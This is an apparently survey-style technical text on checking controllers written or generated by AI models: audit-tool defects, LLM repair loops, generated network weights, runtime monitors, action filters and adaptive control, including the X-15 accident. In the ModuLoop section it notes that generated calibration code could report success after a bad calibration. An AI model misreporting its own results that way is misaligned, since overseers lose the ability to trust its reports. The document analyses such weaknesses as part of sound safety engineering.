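The safety proofs establish less than the first row suggests. The simulator restricts the controller to a list of permitted reductions, which excludes any that would overshoot the target or exceed the mill's limit. The proof shows that every permitted reduction is safe, so it would also hold for a program that picked one at random. A real mill would need the same enforcement. None of the eleven requirements covers force or torque, so the best program could pass the audit and still exceed the limits on them.

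### Defects in the audit tool

When Siboni and colleagues first ran the audit on all the programs, they found five defects in the audit itself. The test generator caused 22 false alarms. It made its lists of permitted waiting times and speeds one entry too short, so 11 programs that read the last entry seemed to violate the safety requirements. It also permitted a waiting time and a speed of zero, which the simulator forbids, so another 11 programs that chose the smallest permitted value seemed to return actions out of range.

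False proofs are more dangerous because nobody has a reason to investigate them. The translator could not follow some Python operations, and it kept a variable's old value when one of these operations changed it. Suppose a car's program sets its gain θ to 0.7 and then replaces it with a number from a lookup function. The translator would keep 0.7 and prove the car stable, even if the function returned 2.5.

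In this way the audit "proved" for 63 programs that a thicker slab always gets a larger reduction. All 63 proofs were void, though some of the programs may still meet the requirement. The best program violates it. With a target of 5 mm, it takes 2.0 mm off a slab 7.00 mm thick but only 0.7 mm off one 7.05 mm thick, and the 207 test inputs did not reveal this either. The audit also "proved" for all 174 programs that smaller grains lead to a longer wait, because its formula compared a fixed expression with itself. Once the formula used the programs' real outputs, the solver could prove this for only 98 of them.

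The corrected translator discards any value it cannot follow and leaves the requirement to be checked by testing. Engineers can guard against similar defects by running an audit on controllers with known faults, such as u = -2.5x for the car, and checking that it rejects every one.

### A safe program that stalls

The best program has another fault, which even a flawless audit of the eleven requirements would miss. In one test it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. It reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove, but the simulator permitted a reduction of at most 3.4 mm. The program's finishing step runs only if the remainder is within that limit, so the program skipped it and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The simulator treats any reduction below 1 mm as zero, so the slab's thickness didn't change, and the program repeated its request until the job timed out.

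The generated controller failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside the range used in the search, while the hand-written program failed to finish 2. A controller that does nothing satisfies all three safety requirements. To catch the fault, Siboni and colleagues propose requiring the controller to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill permits a 1 mm pass.

Steel mill engineers have another protection. They know each job in advance and can simulate it in well under a second, so they can test several programs on the next job and use whichever does best. Each of the 42 jobs was finished by at least one of four programs chosen from a pool of 156. This method depends on an accurate simulator, and engineers cannot simulate a car's next hour of traffic in advance.

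### Code that a model repairs after a failed check

*Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Bafghi and Raissi, 2026) makes testing part of the writing process instead of auditing finished programs. One language model writes a program to drive a simulated wheeled robot past stationary obstacles to a goal. A fixed, user-defined test suite checks the code's structure, its individual functions and complete runs. If a test fails, a second model edits the code. If the edited code also fails, the second model adds rules to the first model's instructions, and the first model writes a new program. In one run, the added rules included an escape manoeuvre after 25 steps without progress.

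On a flat map, GPT-5.2 passed on the first attempt in two of five runs, and all five had passed by the fifth round. GPT-4o never passed on the first attempt and needed up to fifteen rounds. The suite also requires the robot to cover at least 30 per cent of the distance to its goal within 400 steps, a kind of requirement that the steel audit lacked.

Tripathi and colleagues describe the resulting controllers as ready to deploy, which goes beyond their evidence. The first model's instructions include the pass marks, and every repair responds to the same tests, so the final program is fitted to those tests. The three-dimensional experiments used a single simulated world. Runs on maps not used during the repairs would be better evidence. Newer language models would probably pass after fewer rounds of repair, but this would not widen what the tests cover.

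Yoon, Lee and Sim (2026), in *ModuLoop*, run and repair generated code on a physical robot arm. The task is to calibrate a camera, which means calculating how positions in its image correspond to positions of the arm. A simulator first rejects arm positions that are out of reach or would cause a collision. In their tests, all the positions chosen this way were reachable, compared with 57 per cent of those calculated from the arm's geometry alone. GPT-4o then writes the calibration program. If the program crashes, the model inserts print statements to test possible causes, runs it again and repairs it.

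If the program runs without an error, an evaluator judges the calibration from the program's printed messages. A generated program that miscalculates its own error could therefore report success after a bad calibration. The test suite in the wheeled-robot study avoids this weakness because the user defines the tests and the repairs change only the code and the instructions. For a physical arm, an independent measurement of its position would serve the same purpose. Each faulty version repaired on hardware has already controlled the arm, so the simulator has to screen out dangerous movements beforehand.

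### When one model also writes the requirements

The language-model agents in *AI Control Scientist* write the numerical requirements, the controller code and the reward for tuning it. If the first agent misunderstands the customer, the later work can be fully consistent with a wrong requirement.

Suppose a customer asks an AI model for a controller that keeps a car inside a lane 3 metres wide. The model writes the requirement that x, the position of the car's centre relative to the middle of the lane, stays between -1.5 and 1.5 metres. But the car is 1.8 metres wide, so x must stay between -0.6 and 0.6 to keep the whole car in the lane. The model then writes a controller that lets the car drift 1.4 metres from the middle, along with tests that fail only if the drift exceeds 1.5 metres. The controller passes every test, and a solver can prove that it meets the written requirement, but the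 car can still cross the line.

Having different authors write the controller and its tests reduces the risk that both rest on the same misreading of the request. If each author misreads the request in 5 per cent of projects, and their errors are independent, both misread it in only 0.25 per cent. If one model derives both the controller and the tests from the same misreading, the tests miss the error in the full 5 per cent. Using a second language model to write the tests may give less protection than this calculation suggests, because models trained on similar text may misread a request in the same way.

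It is safer for an engineer to write the requirement from the customer's request before seeing the code. The engineer can also run the model's tests on a controller that should fail, such as one that holds the car at x = 1. If it passes, either the tests or the requirement must be wrong.

### Settings for a conventional controller

When a model supplies only settings, engineers already know the controller's code and can often prove in advance which values are safe. In the lane-keeping car, suppose the other model chooses θ in u = -θx, and the plant's factor may be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3. The closed loop is stable for every factor in that range if θ is between 0.3 and 2.1. Engineers then only need to check that a proposed θ falls between those limits, even if the model that proposed it is unreliable.

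For some controllers, such as those that use model predictive control (MPC), no such range is known. At every step, MPC searches for a short sequence of actions that minimizes a cost function, then applies the first action. The weights in the cost function determine, for example, how MPC balances accuracy against effort. A language model can propose weights that are valid numbers but make the robot behave badly, and finding this out takes a complete run.

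*Learning to Probe LLM-Guided Controllers for Hallucinations via Conformally Regularized Prompt Sampling* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2026) describes a predictor trained to estimate the result of a run before it happens. The language model receives a description of a task and its priorities and returns seven cost weights. The predictor uses the same description to estimate a score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of how close the robot gets to its target, how soon it arrives, how little effort it uses and how smoothly it moves.

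A text-processing network turns the description into a list of numbers Φ, and the prediction is the weighted sum Φ·ω. After a run with actual score Y, the program updates the predictor's weights:

new ω = ω + 2η(Y - Φ·ω)Φ

where η is a small step size. Since runs are expensive, a method called CERES selects the task description with the highest value of

g - λh

where g and h are each scaled from 0 to 1. The term g is large for descriptions unlike those already tried. The term h is large where the scores of similar descriptions remain scattered after a correction for the predictor's systematic error, since further runs there would teach it little. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

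The robots were two kinds of small drone, the Crazyflie and the DJI Tello, and two legged robots, the SpiderPi Pro and the JetHexa. With several robots running tasks in parallel, CERES cut the mean squared prediction error by 9 per cent in 9 rounds. Choosing tasks at random took 187 rounds to do the same. The predictor explained 13 per cent of the variation in the scores at first and 21 per cent after 10 rounds.

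This improves efficiency, but the predictions remain rough. The typical error, calculated by taking square roots, fell from about 0.25 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average score every time would give an error of about 0.27. The prediction intervals are designed to contain only 80 per cent of the actual scores.

Even a perfect prediction would not guarantee safety, because the score does not measure it. A robot that reaches its target halfway through the permitted time scores 1 for completion and 0.75 for arrival. With 0.9 each for effort and smoothness, it averages 0.89 under equal priorities, even if it hit somebody on the way. The prediction is also based on the task description rather than the seven weights, so if an updated language model returned dangerous weights for the same description, the prediction would stay the same until new runs corrected it. Engineers can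 use the prediction to decide which settings to run first, but they still have to run any settings they intend to use.

### Network weights from another network

A tiny hypernetwork for the lane-keeping car could take the plant's factor a and output the controller's weight, θ = a - 0.5, which would make the closed-loop factor 0.5 for every plant. If the training examples contained only plants with a between 1.1 and 1.3, a hypernetwork that always outputs 0.7 would also do well on them. But if ice raised a to 1.8, its controller would be unstable.

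A diffusion model learns from a collection of finished controllers. For each of three motions of the Unitree G1 humanoid, Cheng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning 750 times and saved eight checkpoints from each run, which gave them 6,000 networks. They compressed each network into a list z of 2,048 numbers and mixed it with random noise ε:

noisy list = √s · z + √(1 - s) · ε

where s falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over 1,000 steps. A second network learned to recover z from these mixtures. Applied repeatedly to pure noise, it yields a new list, which the program expands into a full set of weights.

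Cheng and colleagues tested whether this did more than add noise to the training networks. They measured how far each generated network was from its nearest training network, relative to the spread of the weights in each layer. Then they randomly changed the weights of training networks by the same relative distance. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs that succeeded, averaged over 100 networks.

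| Controllers | Walking | Dancing | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Trained, then changed at random by 0.05 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.4 |
| Trained, then changed at random by the matched distance (0.08 to 0.11) | 91.4 | 86.5 | 78.3 |
| Generated | 99.3 | 94.1 | 94.3 |

The diffusion model had evidently learned which combinations of weights work, since random changes of the same size did much more damage. But the generated networks were less reliable than trained networks, even those with small random changes. They failed in 5.9 per cent of dancing runs, compared with 0.2 per cent for the trained networks. A minority of bad networks caused most of the failures. The best 90 per cent succeeded in at least 99.3 per cent of runs on average, so the group average is a poor guide to any single network. Generated networks also performed all three motions on a real G1 without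 further training.

Each diffusion model in this study produced controllers for only one motion. Liu and Ye tested a generator on new tasks, though these were Atari games, not physical systems. They trained it with recordings of expert play from 20 games and then gave it recordings from eight others. The generated networks beat both standard ways of choosing initial weights in only four of the eight games before further training, but in all eight after it. In StarGunner, further training raised the generated network's score from 290 to 49,220, while the better of the standard starting points reached 21,020. The generated weights were therefore a good starting point for training on a new task, but not yet a finished controller.

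Inspecting a controller's weights reveals little about whether it works, and a familiar pattern in the first layer is only weak evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that the first layer gives the most weight to the waist and hips, whatever the motion. Networks trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation showed nearly the same pattern, yet networks partway between them could not complete the motion.

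A verifier can analyse a generated network in the same way as a trained one. The humanoid networks have only 256 hidden neurons, but they take 99 or 154 inputs and control a very complex plant, so for now the evidence has to come mainly from running each network, first in simulation and then on the robot.

### Do generated controllers need more checking?

A controller's origin does not affect how the closed loop behaves, so a stricter standard for generated controllers makes sense only if generating them makes the usual evidence weaker or harder to get.

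An AI model can generate so many controllers that even a sensitive test may miss a dangerous one. Suppose a model generates 1,000 controllers, 100 of them are dangerous, and a test catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. On average, one dangerous controller gets through. A team that trains a single controller with the same chance of being dangerous would have to repeat its project 1,000 times to expect the same result. Engineers who check large numbers of controllers therefore need either a more sensitive test or a proof for each controller. A defect in the audit can also affect every controller at once.

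Design records may also be missing. A trained controller should come with its data, reward and training log, which regulators such as EASA want to examine. The records for a generated humanoid network include the diffusion model and 6,000 other networks, but these don't show why the network has its particular weights. Generated code can come with better records. Siboni and colleagues kept the strategy that the language model wrote before each program, although the code may not follow it.

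Unstated assumptions are a third reason to check generated controllers. Tripathi and colleagues note that prompts often leave out the robot's dynamics, units, timing or interfaces, and that language models fill the gaps with assumptions that may be false for the hardware. If the model assumes that x is in metres but the sensor reports centimetres, u = -0.7x acts like u = -70x with x in metres, and the car immediately loses control. Programmers make this mistake too, but an engineer can ask them what they assumed. Asking the model later produces a new answer, which may not match what the code assumes.

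Other common objections apply just as much to human work. Code written by people can contain bugs that tests miss, and a programmer who writes both the code and its tests can carry the same misunderstanding of what the customer wants into both. The hand-written steel program exceeded force and torque limits, failed to finish two unfamiliar jobs, and crashed the audit's test program by returning a decimal number instead of a whole number. These are reasons to check every controller, whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

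| Controller | What people can inspect | What a solver or verifier can prove | Record of its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | Every rule | Often a lot, if the code is simple | Requirements and the author's explanation |
| Generated code | Every rule | The same as for similar hand-written code | Prompt and search log |
| Generated settings | Every value | Safety over a range, if the controller has such a proof | Prompt |
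| Trained network | Weights without individual meanings | Some properties of small networks with simple plants | Data, reward and training log |
| Generated network | Weights without individual meanings | The same as for a similar trained network | Generator, its training data and the instruction |

For every row, engineers also have to run the compiled program on the vehicle's processor and test the complete system.

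Generated code may therefore be easier to prove safe than a trained network. For the car's two-branch program, a solver only has to check two cases. Each ReLU in a network has two linear pieces, so a network with two layers of 64 ReLUs can have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, although a verifier avoids examining most of them separately.

This advantage depends on how the model writes the code. All 174 steel programs set their reductions with array operations that the translator could not handle, so it could not prove that any of them gives a thicker slab a larger reduction. Engineers can tell the language model to use only operations that the solver supports, and can reject any program that uses others, though this may exclude some of the best-performing programs. The advantage does not extend to a neural network that supplies the program's measurements from camera images.

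## Safety during operation: backup controllers, action filters and online weight updates

A controller that nobody can prove safe, such as one that steers by camera, may still be usable if a simpler system can override it. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the controller during operation and overrides it before it takes the physical system out of a safe region.

Some fighter jets already have an automatic safeguard that can take over from the pilot to prevent a crash. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The safeguard rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce this kind of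 protection, which works the same way whether a person or a neural network is flying. Engineers prove properties of the safeguard and the physical system it protects, so they don't need to repeat the proof when the main controller gets new weights. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

### A verified backup controller

The Simplex design has an unverified controller that normally acts, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only has to offer a simple, verified way to keep the system safe or make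 it safe again, so it does not have to do the same job as the main controller. For example, a delivery robot's learned controller might find a path through a crowd, while its backup can only brake.

Suppose the lane-keeping car must stay within 1 metre of the middle, so |x| ≤ 1, and its backup controller is u = -0.7x. Before each action, the monitor computes the next state, 1.2x + u. At x = 0.9, the learned controller outputs u = 0, which would move the car to x = 1.08, outside the limit. The monitor applies the backup's action of -0.63 instead, and the car moves to x = 0.45.

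The designer also has to specify when the learned controller gets control back. If this happens at once and the controller still proposes 0, the car drifts out to 0.93 metres in four steps and the backup has to act again. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the backup stays in control forever. The monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) can switch back once the system is safe and stable. For the car, requiring |x| ≤ 0.1 before switching back, for example, would make switching rarer but give the learned controller less time in control.

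The switching rule is the hardest part to design. Engineers can calculate in advance which states the backup can handle, but the calculation may be intractable for a plant with many state variables. Alternatively, the monitor can apply each proposed action to a model of the plant during operation and simulate the backup from the resulting state. It accepts the action only if the simulated run breaks no limit and ends in a state that engineers have already proved safe, such as standing still. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer, and that checking separate moments does not strictly prove what happens between them. Monitors based on reachable sets address the gaps between checks and can also account for other vehicles. In the 2022 analysis, the monitor switches to the backup if the car's reachable set touches an obstacle or another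 vehicle's reachable set.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that these checks can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. The backup supplies a plan, and the monitor checks it before the system relies on it. If a later check fails, the system carries out the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16s occasionally output unsafe commands, but the method provably prevented collisions.

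### The smallest safe correction

Simplex replaces an unsafe action entirely, which is often more than safety requires. An action filter instead applies the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the next state in a safe set. For |x| ≤ 1, the condition on the action is

-1 - 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 1 - 1.2x

At x = 0.9, u must therefore lie between -2.08 and -0.08. The filter changes a proposed u of 0 to -0.08, which takes the car to exactly x = 1, and leaves a proposed u of -0.3 unchanged. For plants that move continuously, filters commonly use the barrier inequality from the safety proofs as their condition.

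At x = 1, the car needs an action of -0.2 to stay where it is. Suppose the steering is limited to 0.15 in either direction. The earlier correction of -0.08 was within that limit, but the -0.2 needed now is not. Full steering takes the car to 1.2 - 0.15 = 1.05, outside the permitted range. Steering fully from the start would only have delayed this, since the car would have moved from 0.9 to 0.93, 0.966 and then 1.009.

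Full steering can hold the car at x only if 1.2x - 0.15 ≤ x, which means x ≤ 0.75. The filter must therefore enforce |x| ≤ 0.75, although the requirement permits positions up to 1. At x = 0.7, for example, the filter changes a proposed steering input of 0 to -0.09, and the car moves to 0.75, where full steering can still hold it.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish in the same way between allowed states, which break no limit now, and safe states, from which the system can avoid breaking one later. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. If it can brake at b metres per second squared and is d metres from the wall, its speed v is safe only if

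v² ≤ 2bd

With b = 5 and d = 10, the highest safe speed is 10 metres per second.

Gusts shrink the safe set, as they shrank the regions in the safety proofs. If gusts can push the lane-keeping car by 0.05 metres per step, the car's limit falls from 0.75 to 0.5 metres. Delays also shrink the safe set. If a correction takes effect one step late, the filter can't change the car's action during that step. If that action pushes the car outwards by 0.15 metres, the car must be within 0.5 metres when the filter reacts, because 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.75. An action filter therefore needs a provable safe set, actuators strong enough to keep the plant inside it, and enough time to act.

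Proving the safe set becomes harder as the number of state variables grows, but it can be much easier than verifying the network. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) proved safe sets for systems with over 800 dimensions. They generated a family of linear controllers and searched for a sequence of them whose reachable sets avoid all unsafe states. During operation, a one-step check passes the network's action if the next state lies in a region that these controllers can keep safe; otherwise, a linear controller acts. The method only works for linear plants with bounded noise, though nonlinear plants can sometimes be approximated this way. It guarantees safety with high probability over a fixed number of steps.

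### A drone in a canyon

If engineers assume very strong gusts, the safe set becomes so small that the filter constantly overrides the learned controller. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by refining a model of the disturbances with new measurements during flight. Their program computes reachable sets to check whether the learned controller's behaviour is safe. It represents these sets as zonotopes, shapes with parallel opposite sides that a computer can process quickly enough for use in flight.

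In a test on a real drone flying through a canyon, the program learned the unknown external disturbances during flight and adjusted the safety limits. This gave the controller more freedom to train without compromising safety.

In the car example, lowering the assumed gust limit from 0.1 to 0.05 widens the safe set from 0.25 to 0.5 metres. But future gusts can exceed a limit estimated from past ones. If the car has moved out to 0.5 metres in reliance on the new limit, a gust of 0.1 can push it out of the safe set. The canyon trial shows that the calculation can run in real flight, but not how often a drone would meet disturbances stronger than those it had measured.

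### Sensor errors and needless corrections

A filter can fail in the same way as a controller if it uses the same sensors. Suppose the car's position sensor freezes at 0 while the car is 10 cm off centre, and the learned controller responds to this reading by not steering. The car passes 0.75 metres on the twelfth step, and the filter does not intervene because every state it predicts is 0. Similarly, a filter does not stop a robot from driving into a glass door that the robot's scanner cannot detect. Giving the monitor a separate sensor reduces this risk, provided the two sensors do not fail for the same reason.

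A monitor can also check the assumptions of the safety proof. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes ModelPlex, a tool that turns a formal model into conditions that a program can evaluate with little computation during operation. Some conditions concern the controller's actions, and others test whether the plant behaves as the model predicts. If a condition fails, the system switches to a fallback.

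But detection may come too late for the fallback to work. Suppose the car is at x = 0.5 with u = -0.1 when it reaches ice, and the plant's factor rises from 1.2 to 1.8. The model predicts a next state of 0.5, but the sensor reads 0.8. The monitor detects the mismatch at once, but the car is already 0.8 metres from the middle, and on ice, steering of up to 0.15 can hold it only within 0.15/0.8, or about 0.19 metres.

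Allowing for sensor errors causes needless corrections. If readings may be wrong by 0.1, a reading of 0.6 could mean the car is at 0.7, so the filter must change a proposal of 0 to -0.09. If the car was actually at 0.6, the original proposal would have taken it only to 0.72. Small steering corrections like this do little harm, but a car that brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle may cause a crash behind it. Mitsch suggests adding the monitor's safety margin to the training reward so that the learned controller needs fewer interventions.

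### Machines that cannot simply stop

For a car or a wheeled robot, the backup can usually brake to a stop, though stopping on a railway crossing would not be safe. A fixed-wing aircraft would fall if it stopped. Hobbs and colleagues describe backups that take such an aircraft into a safe holding circle, or a spacecraft into an orbit that stays clear of other craft. The proof for these backups is longer because it must cover the manoeuvre into the circle or orbit as well as the motion that follows.

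A walking robot has a harder problem because it may be unable to stop in the middle of a step. In a standard simplified model, the robot's weight sits at a point at height z, moving forwards at speed v. To come to rest, the robot must put its foot a distance

v√(z/g)

ahead of that point, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 0.8 metres and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, this is 14 cm. If the standing foot reaches only 10 cm ahead, the robot must take another step, and a backup that freezes the joints or cuts the power will make it fall. The backup therefore has to be a walking controller itself. Its safe set depends on where the feet can land, which in turn depends on the floor, and it is much harder to verify than braking.

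### Training through a filter

Engineers can train a controller without a filter and add one afterwards, but the filter changes the closed loop. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) warn that the controller may have learned to rely on unsafe actions and may fail once the filter blocks them. They instead train the controller with the filter in place, using SHAC, an algorithm that differentiates through the simulator.

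The filter changes the gradient used in training. At x = 0.9, with the safe set |x| ≤ 1, it replaces proposals of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 with the same action, -0.08. A small change in the proposal doesn't change the applied action, so the derivative of the action with respect to the proposal is zero. Suppose the controller is u = -θx with θ = 0, and the loss is the square of the next state. Without the filter, the derivative of the loss with respect to θ is -2 × 1.2 × 0.9² = -1.94, and training raises θ. With the filter, the derivative is 0, so this state doesn't contribute to the update of θ. If a controller has several outputs, the gradient disappears only in the direction of the correction. For example, if the filter corrects a car's steering, there may still be a useful gradient for its brakes.

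One remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

c × (applied action - proposed action)²

At θ = 0, the derivative of this penalty with respect to θ is -0.144c, so training raises θ again. The penalty disappears once θ reaches 0.089, when the controller proposes -0.08 by itself.

Another remedy is a filter called a ray mask, which moves all actions towards the centre of the safe ones. If the steering can range from -1 to 1, the safe actions at x = 0.9 run from -1 to -0.08, and their centre is -0.54. The mask compresses the range from -0.54 to 1 into one from -0.54 to -0.08, which is 30 per cent as long. A proposal of 0 becomes -0.38, and the gradient shrinks to 30 per cent of its size. However, the mask also changes actions that were already safe, such as -0.2, which becomes -0.44.

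Walter and colleagues tested both filters in simulation on a pendulum, a quadrotor, and a house with a battery and heat pump. They trained ten controllers for each combination. The table gives the average return, and values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Training algorithm | No filter | Closest safe action | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | -8 | -8 | -8 |
| Pendulum | SAC | -14 | -1,083 | -424 |
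| Pendulum | PPO | -596 | -10 | -12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | -157 | -333 | -251 |
| Quadrotor | SAC | -1,046 | -338 | -377 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | -1,710 | -402 | -379 |
| House energy | SHAC | -114,164 | -89,167 | -8,793 |
| House energy | SAC | -5,225 | -150,179 | -1,843 |
| House energy | PPO | -2,739 | -2,293 | -339,006 |

These averages leave out runs that never converged. With the closest-action filter, SHAC got stuck in two of its ten pendulum runs, compared with one run when there was no filter. The pendulum has only one action, so the filter can remove the whole gradient. Adding the penalty restored the quadrotor's return to about the level of unfiltered training, but one pendulum run still got stuck. Filtering also made SHAC training on the pendulum five to ten times slower.

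SAC and PPO were not told about the filter's corrections, so they attributed each result to the proposed action. In the car example, they would record 0 and 0.5 as equally good proposals at x = 0.9, because both lead to x = 1. Xiong and Jagannathan avoid this by storing the applied action in the training data. But the data then no longer include the controller's proposal, so a separate penalty is useful for training the controller to propose fewer unsafe actions. None of these remedies proves that the controller would be safe without its filter.

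### A gradient update after every measurement

A filter can protect the plant while a controller's weights change, but it does not ensure that the changes improve the controller. Adaptive control, the study of controllers that adjust themselves during operation, dates from the 1950s. One early method, the MIT rule, is a gradient update.

The designer first chooses how the plant should respond. For the car, let the target be that the error halves at every step. After each step, the program computes the deviation from this target, e = x' - 0.5x, and moves θ in the direction that reduces e²/2. Since u = -θx, the derivative of e with respect to θ is -x, so the rule is

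new θ = θ + γex

where γ is the step size. The program needs only the measured states, not the plant's factor of 1.2. Substituting the plant's equation gives e = (0.7 - θ)x, so θ moves towards 0.7. If ice raises the plant's factor to 1.8, the same rule moves θ towards 1.3, where the error again halves at each step. With θ fixed at 0.7, the car would have slid out of its lane.

The weakness is that the change in θ grows with the square of x. If γ = 0.5, θ = 0.2 and the car is 1 metre from the middle, the update raises θ to 0.45, which is an improvement. If the car is 3 metres away, the update raises θ to 2.45, which is above the stability limit of 2.2, and the closed loop diverges.

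Dividing the change by 1 + x² prevents the jump, and θ then rises from 0.2 to only 0.425. Each update multiplies the distance between θ and 0.7 by

1 - γx²/(1 + x²)

For any γ between 0 and 1, this factor is above 0 and at most 1, so the distance never grows. This holds for every weight the rule can produce, so engineers don't need to check each one separately. But it assumes that the plant follows the simple equation and that the measurements are exact.

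### The X-15 accident

One of the rocket-powered X-15 research aircraft carried an adaptive control system that used a different method from the MIT rule. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then tried to hold it there, on the verge of instability. This high gain made the aircraft respond in nearly the same way at most speeds and altitudes. For the car, this would mean raising θ almost to 2.2, the value at which the car would swing from side to side without settling.

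The system flew 65 times, starting in December 1961, and reached 354,200 feet. NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain systems in the other X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, but the gain was often wrong. Electrical noise or the pilot's commands could lower it when the aircraft needed a high gain.

The gain could also rise too far. The system set the gain by measuring small, fast oscillations, but large commands could saturate the electronics and hide those oscillations. The gain then kept rising until the control loop became unstable and the actuators reached their maximum speed, which sustained the oscillation. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis could leave no control over the other. Pilots briefly lost roll control on two flights for this reason.

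On 15 November 1967, an X-15 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The adaptive system was only part of the cause. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) describes the loss of control at 230,000 feet as following failures in the electrical power, flight control and instruments, which also affected the pilot's decisions.

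The aircraft recovered from a spin at high altitude, but its control system then saturated. According to NASA's 1971 account, the resulting loss of damping and control let the aircraft's motions continue until the forces exceeded its structural limits. The adaptive system therefore contributed directly to the breakup. NASA also blames how engineers had added it to the existing mechanical controls, which let the pilot command more than the electronics could handle. A fixed controller with too high a gain could have saturated the same actuators.

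In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a detailed simulation and proposed an adaptive controller that they describe as provably correct. A proof has to include the limits of the actuators and the shared tail surfaces to cover a failure like this one.

### Rohrs's counterexample

By around 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive rules were stable for idealised plants. Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT then showed that these rules could fail on a plant that differed only slightly from the ideal. Their plant has a slow part and a fast part:

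dy/dt = -y + 2v

d²v/dt² + 30 dv/dt + 229v = 229u

Here y is the output, u is the action, and v is a slightly delayed version of u. An engineer might reasonably ignore the delay and set v = u. The feedback u = -ky is stable for every positive gain k in that simplified model, but it becomes unstable in the full plant above a gain of about 17.

Rohrs and colleagues produced the failure in two ways. In one test, the command included an oscillation at about 2.6 cycles per second, a frequency at which the delays make the output move in the opposite direction to the action. The adaptive rule uses a derivative from the simplified model, and this derivative has the wrong sign at that frequency, so the gains keep growing. In another test, the command was constant and a small oscillating disturbance affected the measured output. The plant seemed to behave well for a long time while the gain drifted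 upwards, but the output diverged once the gain passed the limit.

The car's gain, θ, drifts similarly under the MIT rule, but downward. Suppose θ is 0.7, the car is in the middle of the lane, and a random error makes the sensor read n. The controller steers by -0.7n, so the next reading is -0.7n plus a new error. This deviates from the target by -1.2n plus the new error. The rule multiplies the deviation by the old reading, n, and the product averages -1.2n² instead of zero. With γ = 0.5 and typical errors of 5 cm, θ falls by about 0.0015 per step on average, although it started at the right value. It levels off at about 0.22, just above the stability limit of 0.2.

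### Projection and leakage

Projection limits the weight to a range that engineers have proved safe. If an update would take θ outside that range, the program sets it to the nearest limit. For a plant factor between 1.1 and 1.3, a suitable range is just inside 0.3 to 2.1. With the actual factor of 1.2, sensor noise can lower θ only to about 0.3, where the error still shrinks by about 10 per cent per step.

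If a plant has several state variables, changing the weights during operation can make it unstable even when every fixed setting in the range is stable. In the earlier closed loop, x becomes 0.5x + 2y and y becomes 0.5y, while in its mirror image, x becomes 0.5x and y becomes 0.5y + 2x. Each loop is stable by itself, but alternating between them multiplies some states by about 4.5 every two steps. Engineers can rule this out by finding a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every setting in the range, or by proving that the weights change slowly enough.

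Leakage pulls the weight back towards a trusted value θ₀ at every step:

new θ = θ + γex - λ(θ - θ₀)

With θ₀ = 0.7, λ = 0.01 and the same sensor noise, θ levels off at about 0.57 instead of 0.22. But leakage also counteracts useful adaptation. On ice with a plant factor of 1.8, θ should be 1.3, but leakage pulls it back towards 0.7 whenever the car is near the middle and the deviations are small. As a result, the car settles about 6 cm from the middle even with exact measurements.

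### Learning in flight and on robots

From 2006 to 2008, NASA returned to adaptive flight control, testing a neural network that changed during flight. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that the network improved pitch control when the aircraft's structure was damaged. The project also raised concerns about complex design and unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In 2009, NASA started another project, partly to develop adaptive controllers that engineers could verify and validate thoroughly.

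In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (2024), Konatala, Müller and colleagues report flight tests of online reinforcement learning on a Cessna Citation II passenger jet. They describe the flights as the world's first demonstration of such a system on this class of aircraft, and report that it learned and adapted in real time. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* explains the method. The program uses recent measurements to estimate a local linear model of how changes in the controls affect the aircraft's motion, then finds the feedback that minimises a quadratic cost under that model. The numbers it adjusts have clear physical meanings, which makes it easier to set limits on them.

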